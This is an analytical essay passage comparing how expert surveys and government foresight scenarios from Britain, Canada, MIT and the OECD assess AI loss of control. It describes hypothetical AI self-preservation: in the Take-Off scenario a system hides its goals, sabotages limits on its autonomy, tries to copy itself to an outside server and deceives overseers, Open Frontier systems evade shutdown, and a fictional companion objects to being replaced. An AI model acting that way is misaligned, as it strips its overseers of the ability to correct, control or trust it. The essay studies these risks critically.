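The missing half matters a great deal for AI because Bostrom uses "intelligent life" to mean more than *Homo sapiens*. A note suggests that the term covers anything capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, and an advanced AI might well meet that description. If AI systems killed everybody and then carried on doing science, intelligent life from Earth would still exist. Read literally, the glossary would not count human extinction as existential in that case, nor would it count a future in which AI systems kept people as pets.

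Bostrom's full definition of existential risk can cover both extinction and survival without power. He considers a future in which machines without conscious experience replace biological intelligence as much an existential catastrophe as extinction. Nobody would be there to enjoy the rich civilisation the machines sustained, so most of the future's potential value would be lost. A humanity that survived without power could qualify for the same reason, if its prospects were permanently and drastically worse.

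The survey's grid uses yet another standard, under which a completely ruined life counts as crushing even if nobody dies. A respondent could therefore choose both top grades without expecting humans to become extinct. Respondents were not grading extinction, although a reader may well picture it when the study describes loss of power as potentially existential "for humanity".

Values also affect the grades. Bostrom points out that the seriousness of a risk depends on the standard used to judge the outcome. A respondent who would welcome animal representatives in parliament would hardly call them crushing, while another might see them as the end of human self-government. Better knowledge of AI could help people judge whether machines are likely to take over and what would follow, but it wouldn't settle how bad it would be to live well under their rule.

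### The case for leaving out likelihood

The researchers chose not to ask about likelihood, arguing that very serious risks require preparation whatever their probability. They didn't ask about timing either, because crises can develop unexpectedly and people need to be ready to react quickly.

Bostrom compares an uncertain danger to a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. Someone who can't tell should stay out, even without a precise probability. Large enough stakes can also justify acting against a very small risk. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10 million billion future human lives, so reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives on average. This result depends on counting future lives as much as present ones, which not everybody accepts.

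Low estimates can also be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious error, in which case the true risk is one in ten. The overall risk is then about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the original estimate. Bostrom uses this kind of reasoning to warn against dismissing a risk because its calculated probability is tiny.

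But all of these arguments use probability. Bostrom treats it as the third component of a risk's seriousness, alongside scope and severity, and compares positions on the grid only for risks that are equally likely. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) set out an earlier version of the grid and added that a risk is more serious if people's actions can substantially change its probability. The Joint Research Centre kept scope and severity, which fit on a flat chart, and dropped probability.

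The researchers' argument also assumes that people already know which risks are very serious, which is what the survey was meant to find out. The argument is little help in assessing price-fixing by cartels, which was on the same questionnaire. Even among the worst risks, a government has to divide a limited budget. When the researchers asked which risks were missing, the suggestions included aliens. An alien conquest would presumably be pan-generational and crushing, so the grid would place it alongside environmental degradation, which is already happening. Preparing equally for both would be silly, but the grid alone provides no basis for giving one priority over the other.

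The best defence of omitting likelihood is that a panel chosen for its general experience of risk may have had no sound basis for estimating the chance of an AI takeover, and a precise percentage could have looked more authoritative than it was. The researchers could still have offered a few broad likelihood bands and a "don't know" option, and reported the answers separately from severity. Policy Horizons Canada asked respondents for both likelihood and timing, and other surveys have asked AI researchers for probabilities.

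Leaving out timing is easier to justify. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that forecasters were as likely to date a development too late as too early. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. If the same is true of a loss of human power, a question about likelihood would have made better use of the panel than one about dates.

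### How reliable are Delphi surveys about future technology?

The main argument for the Delphi method is that it usually outperforms the obvious alternatives. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed studies comparing them. Delphi groups beat a simple combination of people's separate estimates in 12 studies and lost in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and lost in one. Each comparison also included two ties. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. The Joint Research Centre therefore had good reason to prefer a Delphi survey to a meeting. But researchers can only tell which method did better on questions with a known answer, and nobody knows how severe a future loss of human power would be.

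Harold Sackman's *Delphi Critique* (1975), the best-known attack on the method, argued that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from those of laypeople, that the questions were vague, and that the apparent consensus came from group suggestion. Sackman also acknowledged not having compared Delphi systematically with competing techniques. The complaint about vague questions applies directly to a risk that respondents knew only by a short name. Group suggestion is harder to detect here. Respondents didn't all end up with the same view, but how far they moved can't be known without their first answers.

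Later evidence suggests that seeing the group's answers doesn't reliably help. Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025), in *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys*, analysed five national surveys from Japan, Germany, the UK and Russia. Experts' ratings of how important each topic was shifted systematically between the first and second rounds. In most cases the ratings also became more spread out, although the second round was supposed to bring them closer together. Ratings of importance are a closer match for the Joint Research Centre's ratings than predictions with a date would be.

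Predictions with a date can at least be checked. Researchers at HSE University in Russia checked forecasts on 167 transport topics, from high-speed rail to autonomous vehicles, from Japan's long series of Delphi surveys. Only about a quarter came true, according to *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*. The second round was slightly less accurate than the first, at 23.4% against 26.4%. One of the researchers suggests that feedback can pressure people to conform and so suppress unusual opinions that might be right.

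Transport is unusually hard to forecast because railways and airports take decades to build and replace. Forecasts about computing have a better record. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they expected by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* found that about 80% of those in computers and communication came true, compared with 50% or less in every other field. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* found an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020, again with better results for information technologies. Neither set of forecasts came from a Delphi survey, and the studies measured accuracy in different ways, so their scores don't mean that Delphi is three times worse.

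The Joint Research Centre's respondents graded how bad an outcome would be if it happened. They did not predict whether machines would gain new abilities or who would hold power afterwards, so no success rate for past forecasts can be applied to their answers. The record of forecasts in computing is a reason to take experts seriously when they expect machines to gain some new ability, but who holds power afterwards also depends on laws, elections and whether anyone keeps the means to switch the machines off.

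A Policy Delphi is a type of Delphi survey in which the organisers look for the reasons behind different views and don't push for consensus. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran one in 2024 with 29 European experts on AI policy, reported in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They asked separately how probable and how desirable various developments were, and invited respondents to explain each answer. Several said they worried more about the harm AI could do to society in the near and medium term than about existential risk.

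Ojanen and colleagues also required more than 60% of answers to fall on the same side of a five-point scale before they called a result a consensus. Their measure combines two neighbouring grades, so it doesn't translate exactly to the Joint Research Centre's questions, but the 53% and 50% for loss of human power would not have met that threshold on their own.

The Joint Research Centre collected participants' comments and showed them to other participants. This is a strength, since Belton and colleagues found that many large surveys handle respondents' reasons poorly. If the survey had asked about likelihood and had separate entries for AI and the rights of nature, the same 92 people's answers could have shown whether they disagreed about either of these or about the value of humans being in charge.

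## How likely and how soon do surveys put AI beyond control?

The main surveys don't give a probability or a date for people losing control of AI, although one comes fairly close. Canadian officials asked about likelihood and timing, which the Joint Research Centre did not, but their entry "Artificial intelligence runs wild" describes AI spreading faster than society can adapt rather than people losing control of it. AI experts surveyed by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave misaligned AI, on average, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but a financial loss of just over $100 billion would count as a catastrophe.

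### What "runs wild" means in the Canadian survey

Policy Horizons Canada drew up its list of 35 disruptions from published research, interviews, workshops and conversations with policymakers. Roughly 500 stakeholders, colleagues and foresight experts from inside and outside the federal government then rated the disruptions. The office does not report how many had worked on AI.

In the very short description of "Artificial intelligence runs wild", AI "develops rapidly and its usage becomes pervasive", faster than society can adapt, and few people know where it is used or what it does there. All of this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

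Policy Horizons Canada adds a paragraph on possible implications. The office warns that competition could tempt developers to cut corners and that AI could spread too fast for regulators to prevent its misuse. It also mentions biased systems, invasions of privacy, floods of AI-generated content, and AI's water and energy use. The nearest it comes to loss of control is a warning that AI could exploit "vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure" and so put basic needs at risk, but it doesn't specify whether the AI would do this on its own or for a hacker. The entry is therefore about AI outpacing society and its regulators, and covers AI escaping control only on a generous reading of that warning. Respondents may not have seen the warning, since only the ten highest-scoring disruptions have such a paragraph and the office probably wrote these paragraphs after the survey.

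Most respondents don't seem to have been picturing a takeover. They ranked world war first for impact and the collapse of healthcare systems third, and AI was not in the top ten. Anyone who expected machines to seize power would presumably have rated the impact at least as high as that of failing hospitals. The title could still have misled some people, because "runs wild" suggests a runaway machine and someone working through 35 entries might have rated the title alone.

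AI came tenth for likelihood and sixth overall, when the office combined likelihood with impact. It could rise that far because only four disruptions were in the top ten for both, and they took the first four places overall. "Billionaires run the world" came fifth and, like AI, missed the top ten for impact. World war had the highest impact score but didn't make the overall list.

The office plotted the average scores on a chart without printing the numbers. Every disruption averaged more than 2 out of 5 on both scales, but the rankings don't show how far sixth place was ahead of sixteenth.

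"Impact" in this survey means how much would change, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean danger. Policy Horizons Canada notes that people may see a disruption's effects as positive or negative, and its list includes an economic boom in the Canadian North.

### Why a score is not a probability

The likelihood scale had no percentages, so each respondent had to decide what a 3 meant. The steps on such a scale need not be equal. In the British risk register, the top band starts at 25%, so a risk can get the highest likelihood score and still probably not happen.

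Statisticians call such a scale ordinal because it ranks answers without measuring the distance between them. Averaging ordinal scores can hide what people believe. Suppose ten respondents all take 1 to mean a 1% chance, 3 to mean 20% and 5 to mean 90%. All ten give one disruption a 3, so its average score is 3 and its average probability is 20%. Six give a second disruption a 1 and four give it a 5, so its average score is only 2.6, but its average probability is about 37%. The second disruption scores lower even though the respondents consider it more probable on average.

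A probability also needs a time period. A river with a 1% chance of flooding a town each year has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a century, if every year is alike. The published likelihood question has no time period because the office asked about timing separately.

On average, respondents placed AI running wild six years away, or about 2030 counting from 2024. They could choose anything from one year to ten years or more. The published scale has no "never", so it is unclear what people chose if they expected AI to remain manageable. If half the respondents had answered two years and the other half ten, the average would also be six, even though nobody chose it. Averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, which may be why the averages for all 35 disruptions were between three and nine years.

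The date would be hard to check because AI would outpace society gradually, whereas a world war starts on a particular day. People could argue for years about whether AI had already outpaced society.

### The "perfect storm"

Policy Horizons Canada also asked which disruptions could lead to others, but only for seven that it had picked from its list in advance. Respondents imagined that each of the seven had occurred and chose two related disruptions that would become more likely. From the answers, the office drew a cluster of six closely linked disruptions that could combine into a "perfect storm", including AI running wild, cyber attacks on infrastructure, the breakdown of democracy and rule by billionaires.

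It is reasonable to expect some of these disruptions to occur together. The office also concludes that the six are "even greater" in probability because they are so connected, but that doesn't follow. Respondents may already have considered the connections when they rated each disruption's likelihood, in which case the office would be counting the connections twice.

Suppose two disruptions each have a 30% chance of happening. If they are unrelated, the chance of both is 9% and the chance of at least one is 51%. If they always happen together, each is still 30% likely, but the chance of both rises to 30% and the chance of at least one falls to 30%.

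The question's format also guaranteed that links would appear. Respondents had to name two related disruptions, even if they thought the connections were weak.

### The MIT study: asking for probabilities

MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the effects of computing, ran a more precise, non-government survey with the University of Queensland. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. The Delphi survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and read one another's reasons.

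The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic" was giving the risk a 20% chance of doing that much harm by 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

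They did this for two scenarios. In the first, "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept this description vague, so different experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

None of the 24 categories is called loss of control, but three are close to it in meaning. Power centralisation is a different danger, in which the owners of AI gain power over everyone else.

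| Category | What it covers | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that can deceive, attack computers, help make weapons or spread itself, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | AI that acts against human goals or values, and may seek power | About 17% | 9% |
| Loss of human agency | People delegate key decisions to AI, or AI decisions reduce their control | More than 5% | At least 5% |
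| Power centralisation | AI concentrates power and wealth in the hands of those who own it | 18% | 11% |

Misalignment is the closest match for active loss of control, and loss of human agency is the closest for passive loss of control. The figure for dangerous capabilities is the highest but the least helpful here, because it includes harm by criminals who keep full control of their AI.

The 17% for misalignment isn't the chance of an AI takeover either, because a badly designed trading system that wiped $150 billion off the markets before someone switched it off would also count as a catastrophe. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that every year. The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

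A peaceful AI takeover would be hard to place on the scale. Experts could record harm in ten areas, including deaths, property, privacy and democratic norms, but human control isn't one of them. If AI took control and kept everyone safe and prosperous, an expert would have to record the loss of control under democracy or human rights.

Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but an event had to kill about 800 million people to count. Even the highest of these estimates is about a fiftieth of the figure for misalignment. The death threshold probably explains much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it, because different people took part.

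### Who gave the probabilities, and what they add up to

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the ranking partly compares different groups of people. Of the 272 experts, 125 listed misalignment as an area of expertise, 80 listed power centralisation and 34 listed environmental harm. People often study a danger because they are already worried about it, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have raised the estimates.

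Recruitment could have had the same effect. The team tracked 826 invitations to people who were in its database or had been nominated by colleagues, and 163 of those people completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or an open application form. Applicants needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial pieces of research, but the most worried experts may also have been the most willing to answer three rounds of questions.

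The published percentages are averages, which can hide disagreement, as the Canadian scores can. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities could mean that every expert gave a figure near 21.5%, or that about a fifth were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, the web page for exploring the results, wrongly describes its bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", although experts could spread their points over all five levels. They disagreed sharply about how many points to give catastrophe, and misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation were among the risks they disagreed on most.

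The 95% intervals are also wide, running from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation. They overlap so much that the order of the two risks isn't settled. The intervals cover only how much the average might vary between samples of similar experts, so the true risk could be far outside them if the whole field is wrong.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability and warn against combining these figures. If there were 18 unrelated risks of exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but these risks overlap heavily. For example, one AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon could count under dangerous capabilities, under weapons and, if rivals had rushed the system out, under competition between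 developers.

They argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under many frameworks for managing risk. The two they cite are American guidelines for dams. The comparison makes a fair point about how much risk societies accept from other technologies. But engineers can inspect a dam and study the many that have failed, while nobody has a comparable record for misaligned AI. The 10% is an average of opinions, so a regulator would need to treat it more cautiously than an engineering calculation of a dam's risk.

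### How a question changes a rank

The MIT study also shows that a risk's rank can depend on the measure. Its list of the five most severe risks is based on average severity, scored from 1 for negligible harm to 5 for catastrophic harm. False information is fifth, at 3.44, and misalignment is not on the list. But misalignment has a higher chance of causing a catastrophe, at about 17% compared with 12.8% for false information.

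Both results can be right. Suppose an expert puts 60 points on "substantial" harm from false information and 40 on "severe". The average severity is 3.4, with no chance of a catastrophe. For misalignment, the same expert puts 10 points on negligible, 15 on minor, 25 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. The average is slightly lower, at 3.35, but the chance of a catastrophe is one in five. A government that mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes should therefore look at the catastrophic share. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the five risks with the highest average severity as the five most likely to be catastrophic.

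The researchers also asked all 272 experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyber attacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%. Overreliance on AI, which includes trusting it too much in critical situations, ranked eighth on this list but twentieth for severity. The categories also affect the count, because experts worried about losing control had to divide their three choices among misalignment, dangerous capabilities, overreliance and loss of human agency. A single entry for all four might have ranked higher than any of them.

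An invented panel shows how wording and question format work together. Its members think that in the next ten years there is a 5% chance that AI escapes human control and a 90% chance that it spreads faster than regulators can respond. They give a long blackout 40% and a deadly epidemic 20%. They agree that an AI escape would do the most harm of the four and slow regulation the least. Their questionnaire lists the blackout, the epidemic and one entry about AI:

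| Wording of the AI entry | Rank by likelihood | Rank by harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | Third of three | First of three |
| AI spreads faster than regulators can respond | First of three | Third of three |

The panel's beliefs are the same in all four cases. The Canadian entry resembles the second wording, and it did rank higher for likelihood than for impact. If the office had asked about AI escaping control, its 500 respondents might well have ranked it higher for impact than for likelihood.

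### The OECD's priorities

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked its own expert group to choose priorities. The survey began in August 2023 with 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions, according to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024). Group members had commented on the draft items and helped check them, so they could correct poor wording, but the list also reflected what they already thought important.

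By August 2024 the group had identified 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options (OECD, 2024), and it planned a report on the ten most important of each. Seventy specialists were behind the report, according to PPC Land's *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape*. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published in November 2024, includes concentration of power and incidents in critical systems among the ten priority risks. An AI system that blocked its operators' commands at a power company could cause such an incident, but so could an ordinary software fault. Another of the ten is closer to active loss of control: unexpected harm because developers lack adequate methods to align AI systems' objectives with human preferences and values. Inclusion in the top ten reflects a judgement about what deserves attention and can't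 be converted into a probability or a date.

### What would agreement prove?

The Canadian average points to about 2030 and the MIT probabilities run to the same year, but this does not show that the surveys agree about timing. The MIT team chose its five-year period before asking anyone, because it was short enough to judge from current trends and long enough for AI to change considerably. Its experts did not say when they expected a catastrophe.

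The surveys agree more on the danger that a few people will gain too much power than on loss of control to AI. Billionaires running the world ranked fifth on the Canadian list, power centralisation had an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe in the MIT study, and the OECD made concentration of power a priority. These categories also differ, since the Canadian billionaires could gain power without AI. But all three exercises include the danger in some form, whereas the Canadian list has no entry for AI whose goals conflict with people's.

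If several surveys using similar definitions did rank loss of control highly, the worry would not depend on one questionnaire or one office's choice of words, and a government would have good reason to investigate. The agreement would be much weaker evidence that the experts were right, because the people who answer such surveys tend to read the same reports and work in the same places. The MIT study's 24 categories came from 74 earlier lists of AI risks. Its panel included specialists from the British and Korean AI safety institutes and academics from Oxford, Harvard and Tsinghua, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Many of them would be obvious choices for the next official panel. If three surveys of 100 experts gave the same answer because one influential report had persuaded everyone, the combined result would be closer to one independent opinion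 than to 300.

Agreement between groups with different habits of thought would be better evidence. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, but only "within an order of magnitude", so a forecast of 2% would count as consistent with an expert estimate of 17%. They also cite research on superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Experts in a field often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The experts may understand the technology better, or their field may attract people who already fear such outcomes. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions settled within a few years, so they may be no better at judging something that has never happened.

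## What happens to human control in government scenarios?

People lose at least some control over AI in three of the five scenarios that the British government's science advisers published in June 2026. In the most extreme, Take-Off, the leading AI system hides its goals while it runs critical systems. AI doesn't seize control in any of the four scenarios that Canada's foresight office published in February 2026. Much of the difference comes from the uncertainties each team started with. Neither team estimated how likely its scenarios were.

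### How to build a scenario

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the second edition of a set of scenarios that the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) first built in 2023. The team began with five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and that nobody can predict well: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics.

For each uncertainty, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At one end of the current safety scale, AI systems often act in unintended ways and evade human control. At the other end, they act as intended and stay under control, although some people still misuse them.

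Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 32 combinations, many of which make no sense. For example, AI that can't finish a long task is unlikely to be running most of the economy. The team checked each pair of outcomes from different uncertainties and removed every combination containing a pair that didn't fit together. Ruling out a single pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations. Thirteen were left, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

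The experts voted for scenarios that contrasted with one another, so a scenario's inclusion in the five is not evidence that it is likely. The scenarios do not each have a one in five chance either. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, or to move from one to another.

For the 2026 edition, GO-Science kept this framework but rewrote the evidence and the stories. The framework now has six uncertainties, because reviewers wanted the effect of AI on jobs separated from how widely people use it. The team also renamed "safety" to "security". Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty, relative to what is plausible by 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially more capable than in 2026.

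### Five British futures

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI changes the economy less than people expected. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, which helps both small companies and criminals. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, and the economy booms while people keep their jobs or find new ones. AI is equally capable in Transformation Economy, but it replaces large numbers of office workers and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029.

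| Scenario | Capability | Security | Adoption | Human control in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 | People limit what AI can access and do; AI agents sometimes delete emails or documents unexpectedly |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which gather resources and evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 4 | People stay involved in most tasks, though many can't do their jobs when AI fails |
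| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 5 | AI generally follows instructions, but people overrule it less and less |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 4 | The leading system resists control in secret and runs critical systems |

GO-Science doesn't think loss of control requires superhuman AI, as its Open Frontier scenario shows. The rogue systems in Open Frontier have the lowest capability score in the set of scenarios, yet they coordinate vast numbers of their own copies and cause service outages. Operators lose control of them through misalignment, sabotage or failures that spread from one AI agent to another.

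In the Transformation Economy scenario, people lose control passively, without any AI rebellion. AI agents carry out whole projects, and managers approve only the big strategic decisions. GO-Science expects people to become "increasingly disempowered" after 2030 as they delegate more key decisions, whether or not the systems remain secure. The scenario's respectable security score of 4 therefore doesn't guarantee that people are still in charge.

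### How control passes in Take-Off

GO-Science tells the story of Take-Off under six headings, one for each uncertainty. Put in order, the loss of control takes six steps, each of which depends on further assumptions:

1. AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, and from 2029 the leading system outperforms human experts. For this to happen, AI has to produce original ideas and get good at work that is hard to check, such as choosing which experiments to run. Developers also need enough computing power.
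2. During training, the system picks up the goals of resisting human control and gaining influence, and its operators don't notice. Their methods for aligning AI have to fail, and so do the tests that should reveal the failure.
3. The United States and China race each other so hard that American decision-makers dismiss safety concerns and let the system run critical systems. Both sides have to believe that even a small lead could be decisive, and neither can trust the other to slow down.
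4. The system secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the incidents look isolated and the fixes seem to work. The system has to deceive people consistently, and they must have no independent way to check its reasoning.
5. People still sign off on the most important decisions, but they approve almost everything because they struggle to understand the recommendations. Institutions have to keep relying on the system anyway.
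6. After 2030, the system could launch cyber attacks, disrupt infrastructure or manipulate powerful people to keep or extend its power. It has to decide that this serves its goals, and people have to be unable to stop it by then.

Only the last step appears in GO-Science's outlook to 2040, which describes it as a possibility. In 2030, the economy is growing as fast as in the post-war boom. There are mass protests against AI and unemployment is very high, but the system's hidden goals haven't yet led to a catastrophe. Nobody in the scenario has seriously tried to take back control, so it's unclear whether they still could.

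In the fifth step, passive loss of control makes the active kind easier, because people who approve plans they don't understand give the system more room to pursue its own goals. If nobody checks its work, even a less capable or less deceptive system might succeed in pursuing them.

GO-Science's own evidence leaves the second step uncertain. The office finds that no known method reliably aligns AI with its operators' intentions, but that existing methods "may prove adequate" if they keep improving. Some progress in reading a system's internal reasoning could be enough to break the chain at the fourth step.

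The leaked memo is the least convincing part of the story. A government in an arms race has a strong reason to use its best AI, but also a strong reason not to depend on a system that may be working against it. Generals who suspected such a system would presumably investigate it, however well armed the enemy was. GO-Science's answer is that the system deceives the government well and that the government is afraid of falling behind. That is possible, but the system would have to keep fooling people who have a great deal to lose.

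All five scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. This makes the scenarios gloomier than a forecast, since a real government would probably respond to at least some of the problems they describe. In Take-Off, though, the most important decisions are made in the United States and China, and Britain has lost much of its influence.

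### Why people keep control in Augmented Growth

In Augmented Growth, people stay "in the loop" for most tasks, which means they keep meaningful oversight or the authority to decide. AI can complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer, but people set the direction, review the results and limit what AI agents can access. Law and social expectations help keep people in the loop, as does a shortage of computing power, which stops companies from automating everything at once.

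In this scenario, dangerous incidents lead to better safety research, and then to shared standards among allies, including the European Union and the English-speaking countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In Take-Off, people also see warning signs, but they don't learn from them because the system makes each incident look minor and each repair look successful.

International standards may not be the only thing that separates the good future from the bad one, because the AI in Take-Off is also far more capable, with a score of 5 against 3. Standards that work for one level of capability might not work for the other.

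Transformation Economy is a better comparison for Augmented Growth because its AI has the same capability score and is almost as secure. In Transformation Economy, people stop doing most tasks because AI workers cost much less than human ones and competition forces companies to adopt them quickly. Cooperation between countries is also weak, and two American companies supply most users. With so many differences between the scenarios, nobody can say which matters most. The scenario builders also wrote both outcomes, so the comparison can clarify their reasoning but can't test it.

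People's position in Augmented Growth isn't very secure either. Many workers lose skills and depend entirely on AI to do their jobs. Governments suspect each other of cheating on the safety standards and have trouble checking. GO-Science warns that the legal and social reasons for keeping people involved may no longer apply to many jobs after 2030.

### What changed after 2023

The British scenarios grew out of work GO-Science did before the Bletchley summit. For *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 about what the most advanced AI could do, what risks it might pose and how it could develop by 2030. At the time, there were no universally agreed metrics for particularly dangerous characteristics of AI. GO-Science did not publish its full account of the five scenarios, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, until April 2025.

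Two of the 2023 scenarios covered the risk of misaligned AI. Unpredictable Advanced AI had the lowest possible safety score, 1, while AI on a Knife Edge had a 4, which is surprisingly high for a scenario about misalignment. In 2026, GO-Science merged the two into Take-Off and gave it a 1, explaining that this reflected the story more accurately. It filled the freed slot with Augmented Growth, to balance the risks with more opportunities.

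Counting scenarios alone could understate GO-Science's concern about misalignment in 2026. Take-Off defines the danger more clearly than the 2023 scenarios did, and rogue systems also appear in Open Frontier. The 2026 key findings list AI systems outside human control among the possible causes of serious, "potentially even existential" harm if governments don't intervene.

The evidence behind the 2026 scenarios covers active and passive loss of control, as well as a third possibility, that AI running critical infrastructure could malfunction.

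AI became much more capable between the two editions. GO-Science cites the evaluation organisation METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. This length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It doubled roughly every three months, although an annex to the scenarios still gives seven months. In November 2026, METR's own estimate of the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

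GO-Science rightly warns that software tasks are tidier than most work and that no scenario simply extends this trend. But scenarios for 2030 can become outdated quickly. The 2023 set was more than a year old when the public first saw the full report. Departments that use the 2026 set will need to check whether its slower scenarios are still plausible.

### Canada's scenarios: helpful, unreliable, but not rebellious

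Policy Horizons Canada included "Artificial intelligence runs wild" in its 2024 list of disruptions. Its more detailed study of AI, *Foresight on AI* (2025), contains ten "insights" about how AI could develop, none of which is about loss of control. They cover the future of the internet, criminals and other non-state groups, trust, bias, predictions of human behaviour, small AI models, smart environments, privacy, children's data and relationships. The insight on trust mentions extinction as a story people tell about AI that could make the public more suspicious of it.

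The 2025 report includes a real case of officials relying too much on a machine. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and it wrongly flagged tens of thousands of families. Authorities removed more than 3,000 children from their homes, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021. The harm was severe, but people could still find out what had happened and hold the government responsible.

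A later Policy Horizons Canada insight, *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025), comes closer to addressing loss of human control. It describes AI agents that work for their users around the clock and lists "unforeseen harms" among the possible results.

In February 2026 Policy Horizons Canada condensed 20 insights into four scenarios. Its *Foresight on AI: Scenarios for an AI-enabled World* illustrates them with comics, letters and short stories, several set in 2035.

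In "AI everywhere all at once", AI constantly makes decisions about people, often without their knowledge. In "Wired for connection", people trust AI companions to decide who they should see and what they should do. One couple shares its marriage with an AI called Ava. When the wife who is newer to the arrangement suggests a more advanced model, Ava asks, "don't I get a say in being replaced?" Ava's question is the closest any character comes to resisting human control.

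"Algorithms in the shadows" is the darkest of the four scenarios. Organisations use AI they know is unreliable, and it is almost impossible to work out who is responsible when it harms somebody. A student complains about a friend's posts, and her phone blocks the friend without telling her. A landlord's software rejects a tenant because her brother visits at night to look after her son, and nobody presses the "Override" button on the screen.

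In "Automation's ripples and riptides", employees spend tedious evenings correcting AI's mistakes, and a faulty software update shuts down more than a million robots. The robots only stop working, but this causes chaos because people depend on them.

None of the four scenarios involves active loss of control. The first three include elements of passive loss of control, since people delegate decisions, stop noticing that they have done so, or can't get mistakes corrected. But they can still step in. Even in "Algorithms in the shadows", customers win a class action against a car insurer, which then scraps its faulty AI system and refunds one customer $8,634.74.

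### The other Canadian exercise

Canadian officials discussed an AI takeover at a separate one-day workshop in March 2025. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry took part, and staff from Policy Horizons Canada led two of the discussion groups.

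In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the futures that the workshop considered. They selected five scenarios from the 30 combinations of five possible rates of progress, two levels of controllability and three possible numbers of leading developers. In one, "Rogue ASI", people can't control one or more artificial superintelligences, systems that vastly exceed human ability at most or all cognitive tasks. They list its main consequence as an existential risk to humanity.

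They deliberately favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. In two of the other scenarios, people do control a superintelligence. Scenarios usually leave out likelihood, but they call this control highly unlikely, especially if superintelligence arrives soon. They included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. Their view implies that roughly the "Rogue ASI" scenario would follow if anyone built superintelligence by 2030, though they don't claim that anyone will.

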